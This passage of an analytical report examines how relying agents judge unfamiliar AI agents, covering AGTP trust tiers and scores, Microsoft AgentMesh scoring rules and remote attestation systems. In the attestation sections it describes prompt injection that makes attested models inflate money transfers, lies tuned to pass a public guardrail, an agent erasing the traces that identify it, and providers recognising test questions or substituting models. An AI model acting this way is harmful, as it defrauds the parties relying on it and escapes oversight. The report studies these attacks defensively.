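To show that tier and score are independent, Hood compares a Tier 1 agent with a poor record and a score of 0.30 to a Tier 2 agent with a strong record and a score of 0.85. Suppose both offer the purchasing agent the pump seals, and each score accurately gives the probability that the agent will deliver.

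| | Verified, 0.30 | Unverified, 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Average result of paying $9,000 in advance | $6,000 loss | $500 loss |
| Average result of paying on delivery | $125 gain | $812.50 gain |
| Does the tier allow a sale? | Yes | No |

The purchasing agent should refuse to pay either seller in advance. Paying on delivery is worthwhile with either seller, but much better with the unverified one. But the unverified seller is in Tier 2, which rules out financial transactions, so the agent may buy only from the other seller, which has the worse record. The agent may let the unverified seller look up the specifications for the seals but do nothing else.

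The restriction makes sense for an advance payment but is too strict for payment on delivery, where the manufacturer risks only $250. The unverified seller could avoid the restriction by completing a Tier 1 check, but Hood has not yet specified how an agent moves up a tier.

The draft doesn't set score thresholds. A relying agent might send the verified seller's requests to a person for review, give the seller fewer permissions, or refuse to let other agents delegate work to it.

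### The signature and the age of a score

The issuer signs the Identity Document, including the score, when it was calculated and any component scores. A seller therefore can't raise its score or change its timestamp without invalidating the signature. Before a relying agent uses a score to decide on permissions, it must check that the signature is valid, the score is between 0 and 1, the calculation is recent enough, and the issuer is one whose scores it accepts.

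| Action | Recommended maximum age of the score |
|---|---|
| Reading | 24 hours |
| Running a task with no outside effect | 1 hour |
| Writing data or making other outside changes | 5 minutes |
| Delegating elevated authority | 1 minute |
| Payments | 30 seconds |

These limits fit poorly with the advice to issuers to recalculate trading agents' scores at least every five minutes. If an issuer recalculates exactly that often, a score is recent enough for a payment only 10% of the time. Hood also wants most scores to be within the limits when relying agents use them, which for payments would require recalculating more than once a minute.

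A recently calculated score can also rest on old evidence. If seals normally take three weeks to arrive, a score calculated ten seconds ago can't reflect last week's orders. The 30-second limit is more useful when the issuer suddenly learns something new, for example that an attacker has taken over the seller's agent.

When a score is too old, the relying agent should get a current one or refuse the deal. If it substitutes a neutral 0.50, a seller with a score of 0.30 gains by presenting an expired document. The same applies to a score without a time. Under the June version, relying agents were to reject such a score, but under the October revision they are to treat the agent as one without a score.

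### Capping the score by provenance

An issuer can build the overall score from components for provenance, attestation, behavioral history, reputation among peers, and compliance with policy. Hood advises letting a low value for provenance or attestation dominate the score, rather than using a simple average, in which a high value for one component can make up for a low value for another. For example, an agent with 0.10 for provenance and 0.90 for three other components averages 0.70, but gets at most 0.10 if provenance caps the score.

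The argument for a cap is that a good record is useful only if it belongs to the agent that presents it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a selling agent represents the company it names. That company delivers 90% of the time, and an impostor never delivers. The chance of delivery is 0.10 × 0.90, or 9%. Even a perfect record would raise it only to 10%, the chance that the agent is genuine.

A cap is too harsh when weak provenance means only that nobody has checked. Suppose 10% of agents represent the company they name and deliver 90% of the time, while the rest deliver half the time. The chance of delivery is then 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.50, or 54%. An issuer should therefore distinguish a failed identity check from a missing one.

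The advice also undermines the separation between tier and score. The provenance component includes the verification path, so a cap would normally keep an unverified agent below 0.85, the score of the unverified agent in Hood's example. A relying agent that applies both the cap and the Tier 2 restrictions penalizes the agent twice for the same missing check. If the issuer publishes the components, the relying agent can avoid this by using the tier for identity and the behavioral history component for conduct.

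### A tier the operator can declare

When a server loads an agent's Identity Document, any tier written in the document overrides the one in the registration record. Hood says this is meant to preserve the operator's intent. An operator whose record lists Tier 2 can therefore write Tier 1 in the document. The server then omits the automatic warning and should report Tier 1 with every response. The draft allows relying agents to act on that report without opening the document.

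The main protocol draft offers some protection by requiring the verification path in the document to match the one in the registration record, so a document that falsely claims Tier 1 may still show a Tier 2 path. The draft recommends that a registrar sign the document in live systems but allows unsigned documents in some deployments. The document format's entry at IANA, which keeps the internet's technical registries, describes version 1 as unsigned and advises against using it for trust decisions where attackers may be present.

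The four checks on a score don't cover the tier. To verify the tier, the purchasing agent has to get the registration record and compare its hash with the seller's ID, confirm that the record comes from a platform it trusts, read the tier and path in the record, and check the domain or the log. A false declaration fails this test because changing the registration record would change the ID. If the purchasing agent skips the test, a fraudster can get Tier 1 treatment by editing one line.

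Under AGTP, if a network failure prevents the relying agent from confirming the platform's key, the agent treats the seller as lower-tier. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* instead requires agents to deny access whenever an identity check fails. Both approaches block the payment, but under AGTP the seller may still be able to read documents.

### A log entry in place of a domain

The draft treats all three paths to Tier 1 as equally strong, but a log entry proves less about identity than control of a domain does. *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) requires each platform to run its own log and allows only that platform to add entries. The platform checks the signature, the issuer's name, the format and whether the hash matches before it adds an entry, but none of these checks establishes who operates the agent.

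A valid log entry therefore shows that a platform registered the agent, which is also true of a registered Tier 2 agent. A domain check at least gives the purchasing agent a name to compare with its supplier's known domain. The certificates in the software package might add evidence of identity, but the trust draft doesn't specify what the certificate authority must verify.

The log is more useful as a history, because it records when a platform suspends, reinstates or permanently revokes an agent, and the agent can't remove these entries. Outside witnesses could help expose a platform that shows different logs to different callers, but Hood has left defining their role to a later version of the draft.

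The May 2026 version of the log protocol also contains circular instructions that no platform can follow as written. The platform must put the agent's ID in the log entry, but it can calculate the ID only after adding that entry's receipt to the registration record.

Servers that report an agent's tier also report its verification path, so a relying agent can set different rules for each path. For a large payment, it would be sensible to treat a log entry from an unfamiliar platform as no better than Tier 2.

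### What the issuer's number means

The AGTP draft lets each issuer choose its own scoring formula, but recommends that issuers use at least three components, publish their method and prefer observable evidence to compliance with their own policies. In the draft's sample document, the four available components are 0.95, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.85. Their average is 0.825, but the overall score is 0.78, and the draft gives no formula to explain the difference.

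Two issuers can therefore give the same agent different scores, and a score of 0.85 doesn't necessarily mean that the agent succeeds 85% of the time. A relying agent should compare an issuer's past scores with actual outcomes. If sellers with scores of about 0.85 delivered on 70% of orders, the relying agent should use 0.70 as the probability of delivery when deciding whether to pay.

The score may also measure the wrong kind of conduct. Behavioral history covers violations of permissions and budgets, rejected results from delegated tasks, and time in service. A seller that takes $9,000 and ships nothing may not have broken any of the protocol's rules. Buyers' complaints would fit better under peer reputation, but Hood has not yet defined how to collect them.

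The main protocol draft lets an agent's own principal set its trust score. A dishonest company could give its selling agent a score of 0.99 and sign the result. The signature would be valid, so the purchasing agent must rely on its list of accepted issuers for protection.

### The comparison with credit bureaus

Hood compares AGTP's issuers with credit bureaus such as Experian, Equifax and TransUnion, and invites those companies to score agents. Competing bureaus collect evidence about the same person, apply private formulas and publish scores, and lenders choose which bureau to believe. AGTP would standardize the identifiers, the evidence and the format of the score, but would likewise let each issuer use its own formula.

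The comparison to credit scoring works best if independent companies do the scoring. A credit bureau uses identifiers that governments issue and evidence from many creditors. In AGTP, one platform can register an agent, run the log and issue the score. An operator can also get a new agent ID by registering again, which is easier than getting a new Social Security number. Scoring owners instead of agents would be closer to credit scoring, but an owner's name in the Identity Document overrides the registration record, just as a tier does.

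It is also unclear who would correct a wrong score. Suppose an issuer blames an honest seller for another agent's violations and lowers the seller's score from 0.85 to 0.30. Only the issuer can sign a corrected score. Hood lists dispute resolution among the strengths credit bureaus would bring, but the draft contains no dispute procedure, deadline or outside appeal, and doesn't list them as unfinished work. US law requires credit bureaus to investigate consumers' disputes, but that law protects individuals, not companies or their software.

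An error that sets the score to zero does the most damage, because relying agents should then treat the seller as if it no longer existed. If the issuer admits the mistake, the freshness limits help the correction spread, since relying agents should stop using the old score for payments within 30 seconds. If the issuer refuses, the seller can look for a second issuer, but Hood has not yet specified how to combine scores from different issuers, so each relying agent must decide whether to accept the second score and how to weigh it against the first.

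## Starting scores by origin in Microsoft's AgentMesh

In AgentMesh, a new agent's starting score can depend on its origin, whereas under the AGTP draft an issuer starts every new agent in the same narrow band. AgentMesh is the identity and trust component of the Agent Governance Toolkit, open-source software for companies that run AI agents, which Microsoft (2026) announced on April 2. The toolkit exists in Python, TypeScript, Rust, Go and .NET, and its scoring rules differ between documents, languages and versions.

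### What each origin permits

Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide*, which has no date or version number, uses scores from 0 to 1,000. A new agent's score depends mainly on whether it has a registered identifier (a name tied to a cryptographic key) and a verified sponsor (the person accountable for the agent). The guide also recommends conservative thresholds for regulated industries, moderate ones for general business use, and permissive ones for internal tools and experiments.

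| Origin | Starting score | Conservative | Moderate | Permissive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered, verified sponsor | 600 | Read, write | Read, write, email | Read, write, email, deploy software |
| Migrated from an older system | 500 | Read | Read, write | Read, write, email, deploy software |
| Registered, no sponsor | 450 | Read | Read | Read, write, email |
| Discovered running unregistered | 200 | Nothing | Read | Read |
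| Created by a trusted agent | 0.7 × the parent's score | Depends on the parent | Depends on the parent | Depends on the parent |

These permissions partly conflict with the guide's trust tiers. An agent below 300 is "Untrusted", and operators should block or sandbox it, yet the moderate thresholds let an agent at 200 read data. Agents between 300 and 499 should be read-only, but the permissive thresholds let an agent at 450 write data and send email.

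None of the thresholds covers payments. If the purchasing agent treated its 0.9 threshold for the $9,000 advance as 900 out of 1,000, it would refuse every newcomer in the table, including the child of a parent with a perfect score.

A bad agent can get a score of 450 with almost no effort. Microsoft's identity specification requires every agent to have a sponsor's email address, but the basic check only confirms that the address contains an @ sign. Raising the score to 600 requires verification, and the specification suggests using an email confirmation, a company login or a staff directory. A fraudster can confirm an email address in a minute, but getting into another company's staff directory is much harder. The guide gives 600 in both cases, so a relying agent needs to know which check the operator used.

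### Trust inherited from a parent

When one agent creates another to do part of its work, the guide calls for the child to start at 0.7 times the parent's score. If the parent has a score of 1,000, the child starts at 700, and the child's own child starts at 490. That grandchild starts below a newly registered agent with a verified sponsor, even though its parent and grandparent had good scores.

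Whether a parent's record is evidence about its child depends on what the two have in common. If the parent starts another copy of its own software for the same kind of task, most of its record applies to the copy. If a selling agent with a thousand accurate quotes creates a subagent on a different model to arrange shipping, the quotes may show that the owner is honest and careful, but they are weak evidence that the subagent can arrange shipping. The guide uses 0.7 for both the copy and the shipping subagent.

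Multiplying by 0.7 is also harsher than it looks. Suppose a child has a 70% chance of behaving like its parent and otherwise behaves like an ordinary newcomer with a score of 500. If the parent's score is 1,000, the child's expected score is 0.7 × 1,000 + 0.3 × 500, or 850. The guide's 700 would be right only if every child that didn't behave like its parent deserved a score of 0. Some extra caution is reasonable, though, because a dishonest parent can create many children and use them all for the same fraud.

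The rule gives owners a reason to hide the parent-child relationship. A child starts above 600 only if its parent's score is above 857. If the parent has 800, a declared child starts at only 560, but the owner can register the same program as an independent agent under the same verified sponsor with a score of 600.

The software did not follow the guide's rule. According to Microsoft's *ADR 0016* (2026), a design decision from May 16, child agents had been starting at 500 whatever their parent's score, and could rise to 1,000. A parent at 300 could therefore create a child with more permissions than its own. Microsoft decided to cap the child's score at the parent's score at the time of delegation. The child now starts at the normal starting score or the cap, whichever is lower.

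| Parent's score | Child's start under the guide | Child's start before the decision | Child's start after it | Highest score the child can reach after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 700 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 800 | 560 | 500 | 500 | 800 |
| 300 | No rule given | 500 | 300 | 300 |

A ceiling limits a child's score if its parent has a poor record, but doesn't give the child a higher starting score if the parent's record is good. This seems a better rule than 0.7, because it stops an agent from using its child to get a permission the agent itself lacks, without assuming that a well-behaved agent's child will also behave well. Microsoft accepts that a parent's low score may hold back a good child, and lets operators raise the ceiling manually.

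An owner whose agent has fallen to 300 can escape the low score by registering a new agent with no parent, which starts at 500 and has no ceiling. A child's ceiling also depends on its parent's score at the time of creation, so if a parent at 900 creates ten children and the operator then catches the parent cheating, the children can still rise to 900.

The identity specification partly addresses the second gap by also lowering the scores of agents that have dealt with an offender. By default, the most serious event takes 100 points from the offender and at most 30 from any agent it has dealt with, so a child at 500 would still have at least 470.

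### The four-part formula

The guide calculates an agent's score from four marks, each between 0 and 1,000:

0.35 × compliance + 0.25 × task success + 0.25 × behavior + 0.15 × identity

The compliance score depends on how many of the agent's actions stay within its operator's policies. The task success score falls by 100 for each failed task, and the behavior score falls by 200 for each anomaly, such as a sudden burst of activity. The identity score starts at 1,000 and loses 300 if the agent has no registered identifier, 200 if its credentials have expired and 100 if nobody has verified its sponsor.

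An agent with no registered identifier and an unverified sponsor has an identity mark of 600. If its other marks are perfect, its score is 850 + 0.15 × 600, or 940. This puts it in the top tier, "Verified Partner", which starts at 900. Under the conservative thresholds, it can deploy software and delegate work to other organizations. If its credentials had also expired, it would still score 910, so all three identity failures together can't take an otherwise perfect agent out of the top tier. If identity capped the score, as Hood recommends for provenance in AGTP, the agent with current credentials would score at most 600.

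An agent that never does its job can also score well. If the seller takes every payment and ships nothing, but breaks no policy and triggers no alarm, it gets zero for task success and perfect marks for everything else. Its total score is then 750, which puts it in the "Trusted" tier. A purchasing agent would do better to check the task success mark than the total.

Sponsor verification also adds far more to a newcomer's starting score, which is 600 instead of 450, than to the score from the formula, where it adds only 15 points. The guide doesn't explain how an agent moves from its starting score to the calculated one. If the formula takes over after a few clean actions, an agent would approach 985 with an unverified sponsor and 1,000 with a verified one, so most of the initial difference would soon disappear.

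### How the Rust package treats a stranger

The trust code in version 3.2.2 of Microsoft's Rust package *agentmesh* gives every unknown identifier a starting score of 500, regardless of origin. The default trust threshold is also 500, so an unknown agent counts as trusted.

A success adds 10 points and a failure removes 50, so one failure drops the stranger to 450, below the threshold. It then needs five successes to get back to 500 under the same name, but a new identifier gives it 500 immediately. The scoring function accepts any string as an identifier and doesn't check whether anyone has registered it. A separate function checks that a peer's cryptographic key works, but it ignores the name that the caller supplies, so an agent that has just made a new key would pass under any name.

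These scores are not estimates of reliability either. If the passage of time doesn't affect the score, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time gains an average of 4 points per task and eventually reaches 1,000, while one that succeeds 80% of the time loses an average of 2 points per task and eventually reaches zero. The break-even rate is five successes for each failure, or about 83%. A score of 900 therefore doesn't mean a 90% chance of success, so the purchasing agent can't compare it with the 0.9 threshold for its payment.

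The figures above come from version 3.2.2, and Microsoft's *agentmesh 3.1.0* has the same defaults. Microsoft's *agentmesh-mcp 4.0.0* (2026), a companion Rust package, came out on May 29, and NuGet, the library of .NET packages, lists a .NET release of the toolkit with the same number and date. The README for Microsoft's *agentmesh 4.0.0* describes the same five tiers and trust functions but doesn't state the default numbers, so a developer using a later version would need to check its settings.

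### Other languages and specifications

The Python documentation also uses 500 where the guide would give a different score. In Microsoft's *Tutorial 02 — Trust and Identity*, a new agent with a named sponsor gets 500. *Tutorial 17 — Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring* registers an agent with a verified sponsor at 500, although the guide's table gives such an agent 600. Tutorial 02 also describes a different score with four parts, in which identity has a weight of 25% and all the weights total only 85%. In the TypeScript documentation, Microsoft shows an agent with a score of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and calls it "Provisional".

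The identity specification, a draft from May 17, 2026, is meant to apply to all five languages. It requires every new agent to start with a score of 500, subject to any ceiling from a parent. The guide's scores by origin therefore look like advice to operators rather than the software's normal behavior. An operator who wants to use them can set each agent's score by hand, and the Rust package has a function for this.

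A companion draft, Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025), sets much stricter rules for unfamiliar agents. Before two agents work together, one sends the other a random challenge to sign with its private key. The software rejects any agent that isn't in the registry, and it uses the registry's trust score instead of the one the agent reports. The default threshold is 700, so a newcomer with a score of 500 fails, as a worked example in the draft shows.

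That default protects the relying agent but makes it hard for a newcomer to get started. The identity specification adds 5 points per positive signal by default, so a newcomer needs 40 of them to rise from 500 to 700. It has to earn them inside its own company or from peers with a lower threshold. Trust in one agent also doesn't extend to the agents it trusts, so an introduction from a trusted peer can't replace the check.

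So whether an unfamiliar agent gets in depends on which part of the toolkit a developer uses, and it can also depend on a technical fault. The identity specification requires denial when an identity or trust check fails, but it also specifies a trust score of 500, the default threshold for allowing actions, when the software can't look up the real one. During a database failure, an agent with a real score of 100 could therefore be treated as an ordinary newcomer. Returning zero would avoid this.

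### Scores that fall while an agent is idle

All three sets of rules lower an inactive agent's score, but at very different rates. The guide deducts nothing for the first seven days, then 2 points a day. The identity specification deducts 2 points an hour, down to a minimum of 100. Version 3.2.2 of the Rust package deducts 5% an hour.

| Time without activity | Guide | Identity specification | Rust 3.2.2 | A stranger under the specification or in Rust |
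|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 600 | 600 | 500 |
| 4 hours | 600 | 592 | 489 | 500 |
| 7 days | 600 | 264 | 0 | 500 |
| 30 days | 554 | 100 | 0 | 500 |

In the Rust package, an agent's earned score of 600 falls below a stranger's starting score in less than four hours. Even a perfect score of 1,000 falls below 500 after about 13.5 hours, so an agent that finishes work at 6 p.m. loses its trusted status by 8 a.m. the next day.

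Regular successes don't necessarily keep an agent's score from falling. An agent that starts at 500 and succeeds once an hour gains 10 points an hour but at first loses about 25 to decay. Its score falls until gains and losses balance at around 200, in the "Untrusted" tier. To stay at 500, it needs a success about every 24 minutes, day and night. An operator can turn the decay off by changing one setting.

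The specification's slower decay creates a similar problem for a seller that trades once a week. Its score falls from 600 to below 300 in about six days, which by default automatically revokes its credentials. An honest seller would do better under a new identifier. A more sensible rule would move an inactive agent's score gradually towards the newcomer's score, as Jlassi and colleagues do in their shared-memory system.

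### How far the safeguards help

The guide limits gains to 50 points a day, so an agent needs at least eight days to rise from 500 to 900. It also requires seven days of observation before an agent moves up a tier. Both rules slow down an attacker who is building a false record, but an attacker who can earn $9,000 from one fraud may be willing to behave well for a week.

The observation period may also have less effect than it seems to, because the recommended permissions depend on scores rather than tiers. An agent that starts at 450 and gains 50 points a day reaches the conservative threshold for writing data after three days, and can then write data unless the operator separately checks its tier.

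The trust code in version 3.2.2 of the Rust package has neither limit, so forty quick successes raise an unfamiliar agent's score from 500 to 900, perhaps within seconds. According to the documentation for version 3.0.1 of the Python package on PyPI, a task completed within the rules adds 18 points, so three in a day would exceed the guide's limit.

Neither rule covers a new identity, since a starting score is not a gain. The guide gives a re-registered agent the normal starting score for its origin. An agent that falls below 300 must be investigated and register again, but with a verified sponsor it then starts at 600. An agent that stayed at 250 and recovered at the guide's usual 10 points a day would take 35 days to reach 600. The registry can list all agents with the same sponsor, which would help an operator link the new identity to the old one, but no rule carries the old score over.

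The toolkit's Python monitor also checks for unusual behavior. By default, it isolates an agent that makes more than 100 calls in a minute, fails 20 times in a row or makes 10 requests that its permissions don't cover. A seller that takes one large payment and disappears would not trigger any of these limits. In Tutorial 17, an isolated agent is released automatically after 15 minutes, whereas the guide requires a person to reinstate it, with a score of 300.

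The policy engine is potentially the strongest safeguard because it works separately from the trust score. Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents* says it intercepts every action before the agent carries it out. The manufacturer could write a rule against paying any new seller in advance, which would block the $9,000 payment even if the seller had a score of 1,000.

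Only parts of the toolkit deny actions by default, however. The permission system in the 2025 draft denies anything not explicitly granted. Microsoft's *Architecture Decision Records* list a decision to deny an action if the policy engine has an error. But a client with no policy can read data in the quick-start example in Microsoft's *Crate agentmesh*, which covers version 3.0.2 of the Rust package. In the TypeScript example, the developer writes the rule that denies everything else. A developer who relies on denial by default should therefore add that rule and test it.

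The policy engine also evaluates actions one at a time. *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an assessment by the consultancy Rubinlake, cites Microsoft's acknowledgment that the software doesn't detect a harmful sequence of permitted actions, such as reading a database and then posting its contents to Slack. Rubinlake also reports that an independent security test found 15 ways to bypass the controls. Where a policy uses the trust score as a condition, as Microsoft's sample policies do, any error in the score also affects the policy's decision.

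### Evidence for the numbers

Microsoft gives a short reason for each starting score but no data. An agent given 600 "must prove itself", and one given 450 "needs verification". These reasons explain the order of the scores, but not why the gap is 150 points rather than 50 or 300, or why a child should get 0.7 of its parent's score rather than 0.5. Rubinlake found no cited production deployments that could supply data to support these choices.

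The guide's sample score doesn't match its formula either. The sample has marks of 900 for compliance, 700 for task success, 650 for behavior and 800 for identity. The formula gives 772.5 for these marks, but the guide shows a total of 750. Decay or the daily limit could account for the difference, but the guide doesn't mention either in the example.

If the starting scores were probabilities, 600 would mean odds of 1.5 to 1 that a newcomer behaves well, and 450 would mean odds of about 0.8 to 1. The odds would therefore be about 1.8 times as high for a newcomer with a verified sponsor. An operator could test this by giving newcomers of both types similar low-risk tasks and recording how many complete them properly. If the true rates were 60% and 45%, about 100 agents of each type would usually be enough to detect a difference, but not to measure it precisely. As with any credential, the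 operator would have to repeat the test once having a verified sponsor brought extra permissions.

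## Remote attestation: proving what software an agent runs

Remote attestation can use evidence from a machine's hardware to show whether an operator runs the program it registered, which neither a domain certificate nor a verified sponsor can show.

Remote attestation relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a computer where a program can run without even the operating system being able to read or change it. The hardware can sign a statement identifying the program loaded there. A purchasing agent could use that statement to check that an unfamiliar selling agent runs a particular published program.

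### One exchange from start to finish

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, set out the IETF's vocabulary for remote attestation. The attester is the machine that has to prove what it is running, the verifier checks its evidence, and the relying party acts on the verifier's result. In the purchasing example, the seller's machine is the attester and the purchasing agent is the relying party. The manufacturer can run the verifier itself or use an outside service. The exchange could go like this:

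1. The verifier generates a nonce, a random number that nobody can predict, and the purchasing agent passes it to the seller.
2. The seller's hardware supplies a measurement, which is a hash of the software that it loaded into the TEE.
3. The hardware puts the nonce and the measurement into a document and signs it with a key that the seller can't read.
4. The verifier checks that the signature traces back to a manufacturer it trusts, that the nonce is the one it sent, and that the measurement matches a reference value, the known-good hash of an approved program.
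5. The verifier signs its result and sends it to the purchasing agent, which decides what the seller may do.

Without the nonce, a seller could record an attestation from an honest program, replace the program and send the recording. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), which applies attestation to servers that relay requests to language models, also puts the connection's encryption key into the signed document. Otherwise a dishonest seller could forward an attestation from somebody else's machine and then answer from its own.

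Birkholz and colleagues call this arrangement the background-check model. In their passport model, the seller gets a result from the verifier once and shows it to many buyers. That saves time, but the result can go out of date.

In both models, the relying party starts by assuming that the attester does not comply, which amounts to a default trust of zero. A good result can raise that trust, and the relying party's policy determines by how much. The policy could require a good result for certain actions or, as in the AGTP draft, use the result as one component of a score.

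### Where the known-good value comes from

A measurement is useful only to someone who knows which program it belongs to. This is easiest when the program's source code is public and anyone who compiles it gets the same hash. An expert can then inspect the code, and the verifier can later recognize the program by its hash. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* requires this kind of link to audited source code because attestation proves "code identity, not benignity".

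A seller may refuse to publish its negotiating software, since that could reveal the lowest price it would accept. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that an agent with secret code can prove that some program ran correctly, but not that the program deserves trust. It describes a possible solution in which a language model inside a TEE checks the secret code for backdoors and known vulnerabilities and produces a score, which the attestation ties to the code's hash. A newcomer could then get a starting score without revealing its program, although a dishonest seller might plant text in the code to mislead the model.

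*Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026) describes an infinite regress that arises when two agents want to check each other before they exchange secrets. If each program contains the other's known-good hash, each hash depends on the other. A third party can hand out the hashes, but then both agents have to trust it.

### Two working systems

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built an attestation system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and talk to people and other agents online. The system lets a developer keep the agent secret. The TEE measures a public wrapper program containing a guardrail, a filter that checks requests and responses. The wrapper then loads the secret agent and passes its inputs and outputs through the guardrail. For each response, the TEE signs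 the wrapper's measurement together with a hash of the request and the response.

The researchers altered the guardrail's code 10 times, the attestation 100 times and the response 100 times, and the check caught every change. Any correct signature check should catch such changes, so the tests mainly show that the software works as designed.

Running in the TEE made responses and guardrail checks 25% to 38% slower. Each attestation took another 0.1 seconds to produce and 0.005 seconds to verify. The server cost $0.192 an hour, or about $140 a month, which is 18.5 times as much as the small server the agent would otherwise need. A fraudster who hopes to collect $9,000 can easily afford that, so paying for a TEE is not in itself a sign of honesty.

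*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that also measures the language model. The model runs on a graphics processor (GPU) with its own attestation. Omega combines the hashes of the model, any extra weights that adapt it, the agent's code and its policy into one identity. According to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), agents include this identity in their messages, so a peer can check it before admitting the sender to a shared pipeline.

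| What Omega attests | Time |
|---|---|
| The platform, including the GPU | 8.3 seconds |
| The model | 15.6 seconds |
| The agent | 1.6 seconds |
| Each input and output | About 0.2 seconds |

A first contact therefore takes about 26 seconds. Later requests can reuse most of the measurements, so they add about 0.2 seconds each. Bodea and colleagues also used a proof tool to verify that, under the protocol, a user accepts a report only if a genuine copy of Omega computed the result, provided that the hardware's own attestation works.

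However, the prototype lacked the hardware barrier meant to separate agents from the software that controls them, and the researchers tested it without the measured startup process that the design depends on. They estimate that adding the barrier would slow the agents by at most 0.03%, but they have not shown that the complete system resists attack.

### A valid attestation and a harmful answer

Suppose the purchasing agent, before paying the $9,000 advance, asks an unfamiliar financial news agent whether the seal company is solvent. The news agent uses the system from Jin and colleagues, with a public fact-checking program called Loki as its guardrail. The news agent's developer secretly works for the seal company, which is about to fail.

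In the researchers' tests, Loki let 19% of false statements through. Because the guardrail is public, the developer can run a private copy and try different wordings of the same lie. If each wording has an independent 19% chance of passing, there is an 88% chance that at least one of ten will pass. The developer can then tell the secret agent to use that wording.

The purchasing agent receives the false report and checks the attestation. The wrapper's measurement matches the public code, the signature is valid, and the hash matches the report. The purchasing agent pays and loses $9,000, even though everything the attestation covers is true. Jin and colleagues warn of this kind of case and advise developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety.

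Loki also passed 61% of true statements, so a pass multiplies the odds of truth by 61/19, or 3.2, when nobody has tailored the statement to pass. If dishonest developers can get false statements passed 88% of the time and honest ones don't rewrite their statements, the ratio falls to 61/88, or 0.69, and a pass counts slightly against the statement.

An honest developer's agent can also give a harmful result if it reads a malicious document. Bodea and colleagues planted instructions in the text given to an attested model, including one to add 1,000 to any money transfer. Without further protection, their five types of attack succeeded 90% to 100% of the time. The attestation stays valid during such an attack because neither the program nor the model has changed. Omega's report includes a hash of the input, which can help an investigator later work out what the agent read, but the hash can't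 be used to tell whether a document is malicious.

Omega's separate policy rules blocked all the harmful actions in this test. The rule for money transfers required a person to confirm them. The agent still chose the correct action less often, for 81% of requests compared with 99% when nobody had planted any text.

A genuine program can also sign a mistaken observation. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) describes a tool for Mac laptops that records whether a person or an AI agent made a request to a company's cloud account. Apple's attestation service can prove that the request came from an untampered copy of the tool. But the tool recognizes agents by the traces they normally leave on the laptop, and a malicious agent could remove those traces.

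Attestation is most useful when the program alone determines the outcome. If a published quoting program deletes a customer's confidential drawings after use, proof that the seller runs it in a TEE is strong evidence that the drawings are safe. In the odds test, the same proof has a ratio of about 1 for whether the company will ship the seals, because honest and dishonest companies can run the same program.

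### Which model answers

In the OpenClaw system, the agent called GPT-5.1 through an outside service, and one of the two guardrails, Llama Guard, also ran on an outside service. The attestation can show which services the program called, but not which models those services ran.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines model substitution, in which a provider secretly uses a different model from the one it advertises. Customers have trouble detecting this because they see only the returned text. A dishonest provider can also recognize common test questions and answer those with the advertised model, or substitute another model only some of the time.

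*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses providers that occasionally substitute another model for the one they advertise. An auditor sends ordinary requests, runs its own copy of the advertised model, and calculates how likely that copy is to produce the returned text. This requires the model's weights, which many companies don't release. Honest providers also use different settings and hidden instructions, so an unusual answer does not prove substitution. If a provider substitutes a cheaper model in 5% of requests, 50 requests will return two or three substituted answers on average, with an 8% chance of returning none.

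A provider could solve the problem by running its models in TEEs, but according to *VET Your Agent* (2025), the necessary changes are usually infeasible for large services. Alternatively, a TEE can sit between the agent and the provider and certify the messages that pass through it. This prevents the agent's operator from altering the model's answer, but the provider can still substitute a different model.

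Omega avoids the problem by running the model inside its own protected environment, so it can use only models whose weights are available to it. For a large payment, a relying agent might reasonably prefer an agent that runs an attested open model to one that calls a stronger model through an outside service.

### Attesting to a test result

Knowing the hash of a model gives no indication of how well it behaves. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, try to supply this by attesting to the result of an evaluation. Their method has two main stages:

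- **Audit.** The model's owner and an auditor each send encrypted files to a TEE. It runs the auditor's test on the model and signs a document that links the score to the hashes of the model, the test program and the test questions. The document goes into a public log.
- **Use.** When a customer sends a request, a TEE checks that the loaded model has the hash from the audit. It then signs a document that links the model, its score, the request and the answer.

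The auditor can test the model without seeing its weights, and the owner can't train the model to pass the test because it never sees the questions. Each session also starts with empty memory, so a malicious document from one customer's session can't affect the next.

Schnabl and colleagues tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on a CPU because their trusted execution environment (TEE) did not support GPUs. The accuracy figures are for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

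| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU with a TEE, compressed model | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| CPU without a TEE, compressed model | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| GPU without a TEE, less compressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

Running the test in the TEE cost 2.2 times as much as on the same number of CPU cores without one, and about 48 times as much as on the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the CPU without a TEE to the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect a GPU with a TEE to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. A large reduction is plausible given Omega's results, in which turning on the GPU's protection changed the model's text generation speed by less than 3%.

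The method also lets a provider audit a compressed model and then offer the full one, with an attestation that the compressed model was derived from it. Schnabl and colleagues treat the audit as a valid approximation, but the two models can behave differently. A relying agent that needs an exact result should require the audited hash to match the hash of the model in use.

An audit is useful for a prior trust score only if the test resembles the task. A low rate of toxic answers barely helps predict whether a selling agent will quote prices accurately. But if an auditor gave the agent 1,000 sample orders and the TEE attested that it had priced 970 correctly, the agent would have a quoting record before its first customer. The audit would have to cover the whole agent, including its instructions and tools, because the same model can behave very differently with other instructions.

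### The physical attacks of 2025

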